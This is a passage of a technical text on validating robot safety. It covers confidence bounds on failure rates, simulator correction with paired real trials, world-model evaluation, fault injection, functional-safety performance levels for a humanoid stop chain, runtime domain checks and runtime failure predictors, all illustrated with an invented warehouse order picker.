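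The last figure is higher because sixteen bounds give sixteen chances of being wrong. If each has a 5% chance of being too low, the chance that at least one of them is too low can reach 56%. To keep the total at 5%, the team divides the 5% by the number of cases:

1 − (0.05 ÷ 16)^(1/50) = 10.9%

The team needs this figure if it wants to say that no tested case has a rate above some limit, or if it picks out a case after seeing the results.

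None of the four bounds measures the rate of unsafe outcomes in the warehouse, because jars get a quarter of the trials in the array but make up 5% of orders. If the factors are independent, the 16 combinations tested account for only about 3% of the robot's work. Extending the claim to the other 1,008 combinations requires the assumption about interactions, and even if only interactions between pairs matter, each pair was tested in just 50 orders.

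If the team instead drew 800 orders at random from the usage distribution and saw no unsafe outcome, the bound would again be 0.37%, but this time it would apply to ordinary use in the warehouse. However, the sample would probably include only about one order for a jar with a person within 2 m, while the array includes 50, so the array is better at finding rare combinations that go wrong. A team with enough time should run both and report the results separately.

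Tight bounds for every case require many trials. To show that the rate of unsafe outcomes is below 1% in each of the 16 cases, with all the bounds holding simultaneously, the hypothetical team would need 574 orders per case with no unsafe outcomes, or 9,184 in all. That would take about 459 hours, or 19 days of nonstop work.

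## What simulation can add to physical trials

Simulated trials are much faster than physical ones. In *ROBOGATE*, Kim (2026) ran 30,000 simulated pick-and-place trials in under 14 hours on one workstation. At that speed, the 9,184 trials that would take the invented order picker 19 days would take a little over four hours. The team still has to show what the simulated results imply about the real robot.

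How a team can show that its simulator is accurate enough depends on what the simulator is for. To estimate the robot's success rate, the team needs to know how far simulated and real results differ on average. To search for weak spots, it can use a simulator that gets the success rate wrong, as long as the real robot also fails under the conditions the search finds. A few physical trials can check each suspected weakness, so a false alarm wastes only those trials. But a search that finds nothing is reassuring only if the team has shown that the simulator reproduces real failures.

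### Correcting a simulated average with real trials

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, developed a way to estimate real performance with a simulator that may be biased. It adapts a statistical technique called prediction-powered inference:

1. Draw many situations at random from the domain, such as combinations of an object and its position.
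2. Pick a few of them at random and run each one twice, on the real robot and in a simulated copy.
3. Run the rest only in simulation.
4. Correct the simulated average by the mean difference between the real and simulated results in the pairs.

estimated real success = average of all simulated results + average over the pairs of (real result − simulated result)

Suppose the invented order picker safely completes 94% of 10,000 simulated orders. Another 50 orders are each run both in simulation and in reality, and the robot succeeds 47 times in simulation and 45 times in reality. The simulated success rate is therefore 4 percentage points too high, and subtracting this from 94% gives a corrected estimate of 90%. This correction works only if the 50 paired orders and the 10,000 simulated orders come from the same distribution. If the 10,000 include glass jars and the 50 do not, the correction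 does not cover jars.

Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a real arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They made a 3D model of each object from a single photograph and took over 2,100 more from a library. A tiny shift in an object's position can change the outcome of a grasp, so they averaged each simulated result over 20 slightly different starting positions.

With 60 pairs, the method saved more than 25% of the physical trials for a policy that had learned only to move a tomato, and more than 20% for π0, a general-purpose policy. Testing on the real robot alone would have taken that many more trials to reach an equally narrow 90% confidence interval. In a third test, which used only the easier starting positions for π0, simulation did not help because the real results hardly varied (the average score was 98.3%) and the simulator did not predict the little variation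 there was. All these scores include partial credit, for example for a grasp without a successful placement, so the savings do not apply directly to a safe-success rate.

### When the simulator makes the estimate worse

The benefit depends on the correlation between real and simulated results across the pairs. The correlation is 1 if the robot fails in exactly the same orders in both, and 0 if the results are unrelated. With abundant simulation, nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the differences within the pairs. If the success rate is the same in both settings, then:

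equivalent number of real trials = number of pairs ÷ (2 × (1 − correlation))

Suppose a team runs 50 pairs of real and simulated trials, with a success rate of 90% in both settings. The variance of a single real result is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If the correlation is 0.8, the variance of the real-minus-simulated difference is 0.036, so the 50 pairs give as precise an estimate as 50 × 0.09 ÷ 0.036 = 125 real trials. If the correlation is 0.4, the variance of the difference is 0.108, and the pairs are equivalent to about 42 real trials. In that case, the team would get a better estimate by ignoring the simulator and averaging its 50 real results.

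The team has to check whether real and simulated failures coincide, because a correlation of 0.4 can look like good agreement when only the overall match rate is considered. At that correlation, the real and simulated results would match in 89% of the pairs, but unrelated results would match in 82% because both are usually successes.

Giving the simulated results a weight between 0 and 1 repairs the problem:

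estimated real success = weight × average simulated result + average over the pairs of (real result − weight × simulated result)

A weight of 0 leaves out the simulator results, and a weight of 1 gives the original formula. The best weight is the correlation multiplied by the standard deviation of the real results and divided by that of the simulated ones. When the two success rates are equal, the best weight equals the correlation, and the pairs give as much precision as (number of pairs) / (1 − correlation²) physical trials alone.

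| Correlation | Pairs with matching results | Value of 50 pairs, unweighted | Value of 50 pairs, best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 96% | 125 real trials | 139 real trials |
| 0.6 | 93% | 63 | 78 |
| 0.4 | 89% | 42 | 60 |
| 0 | 82% | 25 | 50 |

With the best weight, a poor simulator does no harm, but the team has to estimate that weight. Badithela and colleagues tried a related method that uses the paired data to estimate how heavily to rely on the simulator. On artificial data with a known answer, its intervals sometimes missed the true value too often, particularly when there were many simulated trials. A team can instead fix the weight in advance from earlier trials, so that it isn't chosen from the same pairs. Badithela and colleagues also suggest combining the corrected interval with one from the real trials alone, so that a bad simulator does little harm.

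A team needs 299 flawless physical trials to show that a failure rate is below 1%, and no weighting of simulated trials can reduce that number. If the real robot has a defect that spoils 1% of orders and the simulator does not model it, no number of simulated trials will expose it. Simulation can therefore save many physical trials when a team measures a middling success rate, but it cannot replace the physical trials needed to claim that failures are rare.

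### Searching near the failure boundary

Evenly spread trials are an inefficient way to find weak spots, because many of them fall where the robot almost always succeeds or almost always fails. Kim's RoboGate method concentrates on the conditions in between. Kim first ran 10,000 simulated trials with a one-armed Franka robot, spread evenly over eight factors that included friction, weight, object size and the number of obstacles. Kim then divided the range of each continuous factor into ten parts and kept the span where 30 to 70% of trials succeeded. Finally, Kim ran another 10,000 trials within those narrower ranges, with extra trials for slippery, heavy objects, where the success rate changed fastest.

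From all 20,000 trials, Kim fitted a formula for the failure boundary, which Kim defines as the conditions under which half the trials succeed:

friction needed = (1.469 + 0.419 × mass) ÷ (3.691 − 1.400 × mass)

With mass in kilograms, the formula gives a friction coefficient of 0.43 for an object of 0.1 kg and 0.82 for one of 1 kg, although Kim's text gives 0.62 for the heavier object. A second robot, which used suction, also had trouble with heavy objects. Both robots succeeded in fewer than 40% of trials with objects heavier than about 0.94 kg. If the invented order picker showed the same pattern, its team would start its physical trials with heavy, slippery items.

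The evidence that the second stage improved the search is weak. Kim measured how well a statistical model separated failures from successes, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score rose from 0.754 to 0.780. But Kim gives 0.754 both for the first stage alone and for 20,000 evenly spread trials, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from choosing better conditions and how much from having more data.

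A boundary at 50% success is also too low for a claim of high trustworthiness. If a robot should fail less than once in 100 orders, its team would need to find the conditions where failures first exceed 1%. That takes many more trials per condition, though simulated trials cost little to run. Like active testing, the search also skews the average success rate. The same robot succeeded in 33.3% of first-stage trials and 63.9% of second-stage trials. Estimating rare harm from such a search requires importance sampling, which corrects for the changed mix of conditions.

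Kim had not yet checked the boundary on a physical robot, but a comparison between two simulators shows why such a check matters. A control model called GR00T N1.6 succeeded in 97.65% of trials in the simulator Kim had trained it for, but in none of 68 scenarios in RoboGate's simulator. A scripted controller completed all 68, so the tasks were possible. A near-perfect score in one simulator may therefore not carry over even to another simulator. The two tests differed in physics, image rendering, objects and scene layout, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

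### Video models as simulators

A learned world model predicts video, so it doesn't need a 3D model of every object as a physics simulator does. *RoboCoach* uses a learned world model to find weak skills. The control policy receives a camera image and outputs a movement, the world model predicts the images that would follow, and the policy uses those images to output its next movement. A person or another AI model then judges from the video whether the task succeeded.

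*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) compares a world model's predicted success rates with the results of more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a policy on a two-armed robot. The world model ranked the versions accurately, but its predicted success rates were too low. The researchers also used an image editor to add new backgrounds, soft toys or unfamiliar objects to pictures of the scene, then rebuilt the edited scenes with real objects. The world model correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would lower success most and soft toys least.

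Several studies report even closer agreement with real robots. *PlayWorld* (2026) trains its world model on a robot's undirected play, and *Physical Canvas* (2026) adds touch. *ProWorld* (2026) includes failed attempts in the training data. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI judge that tracks progress through the task. The test in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) is easier than the others because the world model receives the policy's whole sequence of movements at the start, so the policy never has to react to predicted images.

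| Study | What it compared | Correlation between predicted and real success |
|---|---|---|
| *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* | One policy under four kinds of change | 0.86 |
| *PlayWorld* | Policies with different designs, training data and tasks | 0.88 |
| *Physical Canvas* | Three policies on four tasks | 0.89 (average over tasks) |
| *ProWorld* | 12 combinations of policy and task | 0.95 |
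| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | Six policies, 90 sessions each | 0.983 |
| Jeon and colleagues | Policies across several tasks and environments | 0.989 |

These correlations are between success rates, while the correlation in the correction formula is between the outcomes of individual trials. A world model can correctly predict every policy's average success rate without predicting which orders will fail, so a value of 0.98 in this table does not mean that 50 pairs would be as informative as more than 1,000 real trials.

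A high correlation does not make the predicted rates correct either. It would stay the same if every prediction were 20 points too high. In *ProWorld*, the line that best fits the results is:

predicted success = 0.82 × real success + 10.5 percentage points

On this line, a policy with a real success rate of 10% has a predicted rate of about 19%, and one with a real rate of 90% has a predicted rate of about 84%. The predictions rank the policies correctly but make weak ones look better than they are and strong ones look worse. If the line is extended to very reliable robots, a real failure rate of 1% would be predicted as about 8.3% and one of 0.1% as about 7.6%, so a tenfold difference in reliability would barely show in the predictions.

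Correlations are also higher when the policies differ widely, which is not the case for a team choosing between two robots that both succeed about 99% of the time. Rankings can depend on computing settings too. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) reports that some world models ranked two policies in the reverse of their real order when they generated each prediction in only two steps.

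Most of the reported errors overestimate how often the robot succeeds. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found that tasks looked easier in both of its world models than on the real robot, though with only five real trials per task and policy. *GroundedDream* (2026) suggests that world models tend to predict success even when a policy goes wrong because they learn mainly from successful demonstrations. In *DreamTrue* (2026), a baseline model showed failed grasps as completed tasks. Further training reduced the typical error in the estimated success rate from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, measured against a physics simulator. An error of 7 points matters little when comparing policies that succeed 30% and 70% of the time, but it is far too large for checking a 1% failure rate.

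*MiraBench* (2026) tested 12 versions of world models and found that visual quality was a poor guide to whether the predicted outcome followed from the robot's movements. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from 324,000 short predicted segments. It found that the video's faithfulness to the movements over a long episode mattered most.

World models are weaker still at locating a failure boundary. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang et al., 2026) used a physics simulator as the reference and selected 60 pairs of similar conditions between which a policy's success rate changed by at least 30 percentage points. It then ran the same policies in seven world models, which understated the change in 95.2% of the comparisons. In one case, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees lowered success in the simulator from 100% to 0%, but four world models predicted an improvement,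 one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 points.

The world models also misidentified the cause of failures. In a task of arranging blocks by size, one policy failed while grasping the smallest block in 66% of reference trials and while placing it in 16%. In one world model's simulations, the figures were 6% and 46%. A team relying on that model would have tried to improve placing, although the policy failed more often at grasping.

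Researchers can still use world models to look for dangerous situations that would be hard to stage. The Veo researchers added hazards to pictures of a table and watched what the policy did in the predicted video. The robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and when told to close a laptop, it closed it with scissors inside. The researchers then staged both scenes with real props and saw the same behaviour. This is good evidence that the method can find real weaknesses, but the study does not report how many dangers the method missed. Each predicted episode lasted only eight seconds, whereas the invented order picker takes about three minutes per order.

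### Validating the simulator itself

Contact is especially hard to simulate. Abuelsamen explains that the equations of motion change abruptly whenever a finger touches or leaves an object, and that existing methods of calculating contact compromise accuracy, robustness or speed. Simulated objects may also sink slightly into the fingers holding them, and the depth depends on how soft the user makes the contact. For the invented order picker, the team could measure the force at which jars slip out of the real gripper, with new and worn finger pads, and compare it with the simulated force.

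Camera images need a similar comparison under each lighting level in the domain. Badithela and colleagues adjusted the simulated lighting until the policy performed as well as possible. That is reasonable when paired trials will correct the average afterwards, but in a search for failures it could hide that the real robot struggles in dim light. The team should finish any tuning before it collects the pairs, because changing the simulator later would make the measured correction out of date.

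Delays are easy to overlook in simulation because the simulator can pause while the control model calculates its next movement. In the real world, the robot's arm and people nearby may keep moving during that time. The team can record the delays on the real robot, including the rare long ones, and add them to the simulation. It needs to do the same for sensor drift. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists delays and sensor drift among the problems that can make a sensible movement unsafe by the time the robot carries it out.

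Human behaviour is harder to measure. The team in this example could compare simulated walking paths with recordings from the warehouse, but staff may behave differently once they are used to the robot, for instance by reaching past its arm to save a few seconds. A simulation in which everyone keeps their distance would show few collisions even if the robot could not avoid someone who came close.

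Even if each part of the simulator is accurate, the team has to compare complete simulated trials with real ones, separately for each important condition. A simulator that overestimates success with jars and underestimates it with cartons can still have the right average. For a failure search, the most useful test is to recreate situations in which the real robot failed. If the simulator reproduces 20 out of 20 such failures, chosen at random, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share it misses is still 13.9%. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) warns that policies trained inside a world model may exploit its errors, for example by relying on physically impossible contacts. The team should therefore not use the same world model to train a robot and to assess it.

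A simulator contains only what its designers or its training data put into it. If nobody has modelled condensation on cold jars, ten million simulated orders will not include a wet jar. Physical trials in the invented warehouse might include a few wet jars by chance on a humid morning.

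## Showing that the robot handles faults and notices when it leaves its domain

Ordinary trials mostly measure how well a robot works when nothing has failed. A T4 claim also requires the robot to handle foreseeable failures without waiting for a person. If the network in the invented warehouse drops out once a month and a motor weakens once in two years, a test of a few hundred orders will probably include neither. The team therefore has to cause the faults deliberately, a method called fault injection.

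### Causing faults on purpose

The team starts with a list of faults. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists sensor bias, wrong timestamps, processing delays, weak actuators (the motors that move the robot), network loss, low power, overheating and software failure. *Failing Gracefully* (2026) divides actuator failures into joints that shut down, come loose, lock in position or gradually lose strength. The type of failure affects the response, because an arm with a limp elbow may drop its load, while one with a locked elbow can still hold it but may be unable to put it down.

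For each fault, the team measures whether the robot detects it, how long it takes to respond and what state it ends up in. The team also counts how often the same detector raises a false alarm. Part of the plan for the hypothetical order picker might look like this.

| Fault (invented example) | How the team causes it | Required response | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased camera | Shift the calibration by 2 cm | Notice the mismatch with markers on the shelf and stop | Before the gripper enters the shelf |
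| Delayed images | Hold back every image by half a second | Stop the arm and wheels | 0.2 seconds after the first late image |
| Lost network | Switch off the access point | Put the item down and park clear of the aisle | 30 seconds |
| Weak lifting motor | Limit its current to 60% | Lower the item to the nearest shelf | Before the arm sags by 1 cm |
| Failed planner | Shut down the planning program | Keep force and speed limits active, put the item down and stop | 10 seconds |

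The team has to inject each fault during each of the six skills, because losing the network while the robot drives empty is different from losing it while a jar is half out of the shelf. That makes 30 cases. To show that the robot mishandles fewer than 5% of the faults in each case, the team needs 59 injections per case without a bad outcome, or 1,770 in all.

Response time matters because a fault can disrupt the task more the longer it lasts. *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers locked a joint for a set number of steps and then released it. The longer the joint had been locked, the less often the robot completed the task, even though everything was working again. By then the robot was in a position unlike those it normally passes through.

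The team also has to check that it injected the fault it planned. In *Alpha*, Joy (2026) tested a simulated arm with outdated sensor data, a slipping grip, targets beyond its reach and corrupted plans. Joy requested three severity levels of sensor delay, from about 0.6 to 1.5 seconds, but the simulator had stored only half a second of history, so all three produced the same half-second delay. For the slip fault, Joy decided once per lift whether the object would slip, because deciding at every simulation step would make a slip almost certain, whatever probability the tester had chosen.

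Joy tested every fault with two planners, a language model and a fixed script, from identical starting conditions. With the sensor, grip and reach faults, both planners succeeded in the same 33 of 60 trials, so a better planner would probably not have helped. With corrupted plans, the language model failed all 15 trials and the script succeeded in all 15, but the script doesn't use the text format that Joy corrupted. The language model's failures were harmless because a format check rejected the damaged plans before the arm could act on them. Joy ran only five trials per planner at each severity level, so the experiment is more useful as a model for designing tests than as a measurement of reliability.

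### Safety functions and performance levels

When a fault or a mistake could injure someone, engineers rely on safety functions, each of which detects one specific danger and brings the machine to a safe state. For example, a safety function might stop a robot arm when a person steps through a light beam. Functional safety is the discipline of making these functions work when needed.

Engineers rate a safety function by its probability of dangerous failure per hour (PFHD). A failure is dangerous if it could leave the function unable to protect people. A fault that only stops the machine unnecessarily doesn't count. ISO 13849-1, a standard for machine control systems, groups these probabilities into performance levels from a to e. Level a requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 10,000 hours, level b per 100,000, level c per about 330,000, level d per million and level e per 10 million.

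Observing a system for 10 million hours is impractical, so engineers calculate the figure from the failure data of the components, the amount of redundancy and the diagnostic coverage, which is the share of dangerous failures that the system detects by itself. They also have to allow for common-cause failures, in which one event disables several parts at once.

Suppose a machine has two switches that can each cut the power, and each fails dangerously once in a million hours. If technicians test both every 1,000 hours and the failures are independent, the machine will lose both switches about once in a billion hours. But if one failure in ten has a cause that disables both, such as water in the cabinet, the machine will lose both about once in 10 million hours, which is a hundred times as often.

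For the same reason, protection should not depend on the learned policy it guards. If the invented order picker's policy fails to detect a person in dim light, a stop that relies on the policy's perception will not trigger. Policies also lack failure data comparable to that for a switch, which wears out after a roughly known number of operations. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* therefore recommends force and collision protection that is independent of the task model and that the model cannot directly override.

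Separate protection can also be simple enough to prove correct. *LeanSafeHRC* (Rashid, 2026) presents a monitor written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs about a program. The monitor compares a person's distance, the robot's speed and the contact force with fixed limits, then lets the robot continue, slows it down or stops it. Rashid proved that the robot is never allowed to continue when the monitor rates the risk above "safe", and that the monitor always chooses the mildest response its rules allow. The proofs don't cover the sensors or the choice of limits. If a sensor reports that a person 50 cm away is 3 m away, the monitor will apply its rules to the wrong distance.

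### A certified stop chain around a humanoid

Most machinery becomes safe when it loses power, but a walking robot falls over. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a study from Siemens, examined how far the usual safety methods work for such a robot. A Unitree G1, a two-legged humanoid, carried a small cube between two stations along a conveyor. The work area measured about 3 m by 1.5 m. The conveyor closed off most of its edge, and a light curtain, a row of invisible beams, guarded the open side.

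When a person breaks the beams or presses the emergency stop, a safety controller radios the robot, which should stop and stay balanced. The robot should also stop if the radio messages cease. It can start again only after an operator confirms that the area is clear.

Ding and colleagues divided this safety function into detection, evaluation and reaction, and compared it with a Siemens reference design for an ordinary machine. In the reference design, detection contributes about 0.9 dangerous failures per billion hours, evaluation 5.0 and reaction 1.45. The total is about one in 136 million hours, well within level e. The reference design reacts by cutting the power with two monitored switches.

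The humanoid's detection and evaluation use certified components of the same kind, so engineers can rate them by the same method, although Ding and colleagues have not yet done the calculation for this cell. They have no equivalent method for the reaction. A radio receiver on the robot's ordinary computer, followed by the manufacturer's balancing software, replaces the two switches. Nobody has established a PFHD or diagnostic coverage for this part, so the stop as a whole has no performance level.

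The study's timing figures have the same dividing line.

| Step | Time | Can existing methods rate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain detects the person | 11 ms | Yes |
| Input module passes on the signal | 4–10 ms | Yes |
| Safety controller processes it | 15–40 ms | Yes |
| Radio message reaches the robot | 30–39 ms, with a cut-off at 192 ms | Yes |
| Robot's computer handles the message | 5–20 ms | No |
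| Robot comes to a standstill | 300–1,000 ms | No |

Ding and colleagues give a worst case of about 1.1 seconds, which matches the sum if the radio message takes 39 ms. If it takes the full 192 ms, the total is nearly 1.3 seconds. The time determines how far the light curtain must be from the danger:

minimum distance = approach speed × total stopping time + allowance for reaching through the beams

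At the standard walking speed of 1.6 m/s, the first term alone is 1.8 to 2.0 m. The robot may also be walking towards the person, so Ding and colleagues limit its speed and where it can walk. Most of the distance depends on a stopping time that they can measure but not certify.

In the completed part of their experiment, Ding and colleagues interrupted communication in four ways, such as switching off the access point or disconnecting an antenna, with three trials each. The robot reached a stable standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds in all 12 trials. This is encouraging, but 12 successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 22%, and a safety function at level e has to be millions of times more dependable than such a test can show. They leave the stopping distances and the rate of needless stops to a later study.

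### Reaching a minimum-risk condition

A balancing robot can't always stop at once. If the stop signal comes while one foot is in the air, the robot usually has to finish the step before it can stand still. Braking too hard can make it fall. After it stops, the balancing software must keep working for as long as the robot stands, whereas an ordinary machine stays safe without power or computation.

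*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) proposes a monitor that predicts whether the fallback controller could still bring the robot from its current state to a minimum-risk condition. The monitor starts the fallback before that becomes impossible. This should prevent some falls, but Ding and colleagues point out that the prediction is a probability learned from data, not a guarantee that engineers could certify.

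These findings limit T4 claims about legged robots. T4 requires local protection to keep working after the loss of a planner, a learned model or the network. If a robot's balance depends on a learned model, losing that model removes the protection too. The T0 to T5 scale sets no PFHD limit, so the missing PFHD figure does not rule out T4 by definition. But a robot's level can be no higher than its least supported safety-critical dimension allows, and the stop is safety-critical in work near people. For now, with no dedicated safety standard for industrial humanoids, a T4 claim would be easier to defend if the domain kept everyone beyond the reach of a falling robot, so that it could stay on the floor until a technician came.

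The wheeled order picker is easier to stop safely because its base stays upright without power, but cutting all power could still release the jar in its gripper or let the arm sink onto someone's hand. The hypothetical team could choose a gripper that stays closed without power and fit brakes to the arm. The robot would still need different minimum-risk conditions for different situations. If its gripper is empty, it may be enough for the robot to stop where it is, unless it is blocking an emergency exit. If it is holding a jar above a person's foot, it should first move the jar away and set it down.

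A robot that recovers by itself also needs a limit on retries, because repeated attempts take time and can add wear and unwanted contact. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends resuming work only after the robot has restored the conditions the task requires. For example, if a jar slips three times, the robot might leave it on the shelf and stop handling jars until somebody has inspected the gripper.

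### Checking that a task is inside the domain

A robot with no faults can still be in a situation it hasn't been tested in. Before each task, runtime admission compares the request and the current conditions with the validated domain. The invented order picker would check the product code, the container, the shelf height, the light level and the distance to the nearest person. It would also check that its software and gripper match the tested configuration, that its protective functions work, and that its battery has enough charge for the robot to put the load down and park if something goes wrong.

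At admission, the robot allows the task, restricts it (for example, to low speed near a person), refuses it or refers it to a person. If the lamp at a shelf gives only 40 lux, the order is outside the domain and the robot should refuse it.

Conditions can change after the task begins, so monitoring has to continue. For each condition, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* calls for the assumption behind it, a signal that tests the assumption, a threshold, a response with a deadline, and someone responsible for resolving the problem. For lighting, the order picker might read the light meter ten times a second. If the reading stayed below 50 lux for one second, the robot would stop before the next grasp and ask a technician to check the lamp.

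Slow changes also need attention. If the robot needs more attempts per grasp each week, its safety margin may be shrinking even though it still completes every order. Monitors can also fail. A frozen distance sensor might keep reporting that the nearest person is 6 m away, so the robot should treat an old reading as a missing one.

### Predicting failures

Failure predictors check the robot's own data for signs of trouble that doesn't appear in any listed measurement. As *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) explains, a predictor typically calculates a failure score at each step and raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. A useful alarm comes well before the failure begins, which is when the robot makes an obvious mistake or stalls so badly that someone has to intervene.

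Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, developed a predictor called FIPER that needs no examples of failure. It uses two scores:

- The novelty score measures how unfamiliar the camera images and other inputs are. One small neural network learns to copy the output of another on data from successful runs. On unfamiliar inputs the copy becomes poor, so the score rises.
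- The uncertainty score measures how much the policy's intended movements vary when FIPER samples many of them for the same scene. It allows for several sensible options, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right.

FIPER adds up each score over a short time window and raises an alarm only if both exceed their thresholds.

Römer and colleagues set the thresholds with conformal prediction, a statistical method that they calibrated on successful runs. In the simplest version, they record the highest score in each run and set the threshold so that, for instance, 95% of runs stay below it. A new successful run under the same conditions then has at most about a 5% chance of causing a false alarm. The guarantee does not limit missed failures, because the calibration uses no failed runs. A low limit on false alarms also requires enough runs. With the ten calibration runs used for each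 of the two real-robot tasks, the lowest useful limit is 1 in 11, or about 9%.

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated and two real tasks, with false alarms limited to between 1 and 10%. They varied conditions such as the size of the blocks, the twist of a rope and the starting position of a chair. The results depended strongly on how they set the threshold and whether they required both scores to exceed it.

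| Alarm requires | Type of threshold | Failures predicted | False alarms in successful runs | Average alarm time (share of longest run) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores | Separate limit at each moment | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Both scores | Band for the whole run | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Both scores | One constant limit | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Either score | One constant limit | 93% | 57% | 20% |
| Either score | Separate limit at each moment | 100% | 95% | 2% |

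Römer and colleagues recommend the version in the first row because it gives the best balance between accuracy and early warning. The conformal guarantee does not apply to this version, because it sets a separate limit for each moment and a run has many moments at which to cross one. The guarantee applies to the band and the constant limit when both scores are required, but only under familiar conditions, and the tests included altered conditions.

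A false-alarm rate of 35% would be hard to tolerate in the invented warehouse. Suppose the order picker fails 1% of its orders and the predictor performs as it did in the tests. Out of 1,000 orders, the predictor would flag about nine of the ten that fail, but also about 347 of the 990 that succeed. Only one alarm in 39 would be real, and the robot would needlessly interrupt about seven orders an hour.

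FIPER's average alarm time of 30% is measured from the start of the run, so readers can't tell from it how long before the failure the alarm came.

### Whether the alarms give real warning

The way researchers end trials can make a failure predictor look better than it is. A successful trial usually ends as soon as the robot reaches its goal, while a failed one continues until time runs out. An alarm that goes off after a set time will therefore catch most failures without any information about the scene.

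Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *EgoOddball*, compared FIPER with such a clock on the same five tasks. They scored both by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, so guessing scores 50%. The clock matched or beat FIPER on four tasks. On one of those four, pushing a T-shaped block into place, the clock scored 97% and FIPER 71%. To confirm why the clock did well, they ran 816 new simulated trials with another policy. The clock scored 50% when every trial lasted equally long and 96.5% when trials ended as soon as the robot succeeded.

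FIPER did better on a measure that gives less credit for late alarms, where the clock never scored significantly higher than FIPER and scored clearly lower on two tasks. Li and colleagues also scored FIPER on just the trials still running after a quarter of the maximum time, when the clock is no better than guessing. FIPER's balanced accuracy on those trials was 55% for sorting blocks, 60% for stacking them and 67% for folding a rope. For pushing the block it was 53%, which is not distinguishable from chance. FIPER seems to detect something besides elapsed time on some tasks, but the signal is much weaker than its overall results suggest.

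The problem affects other predictors too. Sentinel, a monitor that Agia helped develop, combines a check for erratic movements with an AI model that assesses progress from images. Under Sentinel's own alarm rule, the clock scored between 89 and 100%, and none of the main variants was clearly better. A clock is still useful because an order that takes three times as long as usual has probably gone wrong, but it can't warn anyone that a jar is about to fall.

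Newer failure predictors work very well in some settings and poorly in others. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor that raises an alarm if the control model's internal signals look unfamiliar or if its successive plans contradict each other. The paper tests the predictor with two control models on six real tasks, with about 80 trials for each policy. On a scale where 1 means the predictor ranks every failure above every success, it scored 1.00 for a kitchen task with one model. For a task with cups, it scored 0.93 with that model but only 0.63 with the other. A team therefore has to test a predictor on its own robot and tasks.

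An accurate alarm may still come too late to help. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, saved the complete state of simulated trials at short intervals, then restarted them from each saved state with different responses. They counted a state as recoverable if the robot had at least an even chance of success from there. Of 66 failed trials with one control model, 14 contained a recoverable state if the robot just carried on, and 34 did if it could also use a fixed recovery routine, in which it paused, put down any held object and backed away. Half of these 34 trials had passed their last recoverable state by step 64 of 220. A simple monitor for lack of movement raised its alarms at step 133 on average.

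False alarms also have a cost. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated how many a robot can afford if every alarm stops the trial and starts it again:

affordable false-alarm rate = (failure rate ÷ success rate) × share of failures detected × cost saved per detected failure ÷ cost of a needless restart

In this experiment the robot failed 13.7% of its trials, and the monitor detected 87.9% of the failures. Each detection saved time equivalent to about 0.09 restarts, while each false alarm wasted about 1.24. The monitor would therefore save time overall only if its false-alarm rate were below 1.0%, but the actual rate was 7.25%, despite a target of 5%. Even a detector that recognised every failure immediately would break even at a false-alarm rate of only 2.0 to 3.3%, depending on which of the two control models the robot used. This limit falls further as robots improve, because there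 are fewer failures to catch.

This calculation covers only time and restarts, in simulated trials where every failure was a timeout. If an alarm might prevent an injury, many more false alarms could be worth accepting. The team should therefore set separate thresholds for different dangers and choose the mildest response that removes the danger, since slowing down briefly is much less disruptive than abandoning an order.

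### Departures that nobody tested

To test whether a robot notices leaving its domain, a team has to create departures, and it can create only those it has thought of. Suppose the invented team tries ten kinds, such as a dark shelf or an unknown product, 30 times each, and the detector catches all 300. As with the ten jar designs in the earlier grasping example, the sample size is ten, not 300. Here the sample also isn't random, because the team chose kinds that were easy to imagine and stage, and it may have adjusted the detector until it caught them.

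The team can make the test somewhat fairer by asking outsiders to invent departures from the domain and keeping them secret until the detector is finished. The test still can't sample conditions that nobody has imagined, and the risk bounds calculated from tests within the domain don't cover any departure the detector misses.

A detector can also miss what the policy misses. FIPER calculates novelty from the policy's encoding of the camera images. If that encoding leaves out the condensation on a cold jar, both the policy and the detector will treat the jar as dry. FIPER also raises an alarm only when the policy is uncertain as well as the input being novel, so it can miss a policy that is confident and wrong. Using either score alone would catch more of these cases, but in the tests, doing so caused false alarms in more than half of the successful runs.

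A conservative designer assumes that the detector will miss some departures from the domain, and so keeps independent limits on speed, force and workspace active all the time. The robot accepts a task only when it can confirm that the conditions are inside the domain, and it refuses if a measurement is missing. Where the robot cannot measure a condition in advance, the designer reduces the consequences of being wrong. The invented order picker might lift each jar by a centimetre and check for slipping before taking it off the shelf, then carry it low over a padded tray. If a wet jar slipped later without warning, it would land in the tray instead of on someone's foot.

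## Estimating the risk that remains

A robot that has passed all its tests still carries some residual risk. To estimate it, a team lists the ways in which the robot could hurt someone and adds up their contributions:

risk = sum over all hazards of (exposure × probability of harm per exposure × severity)

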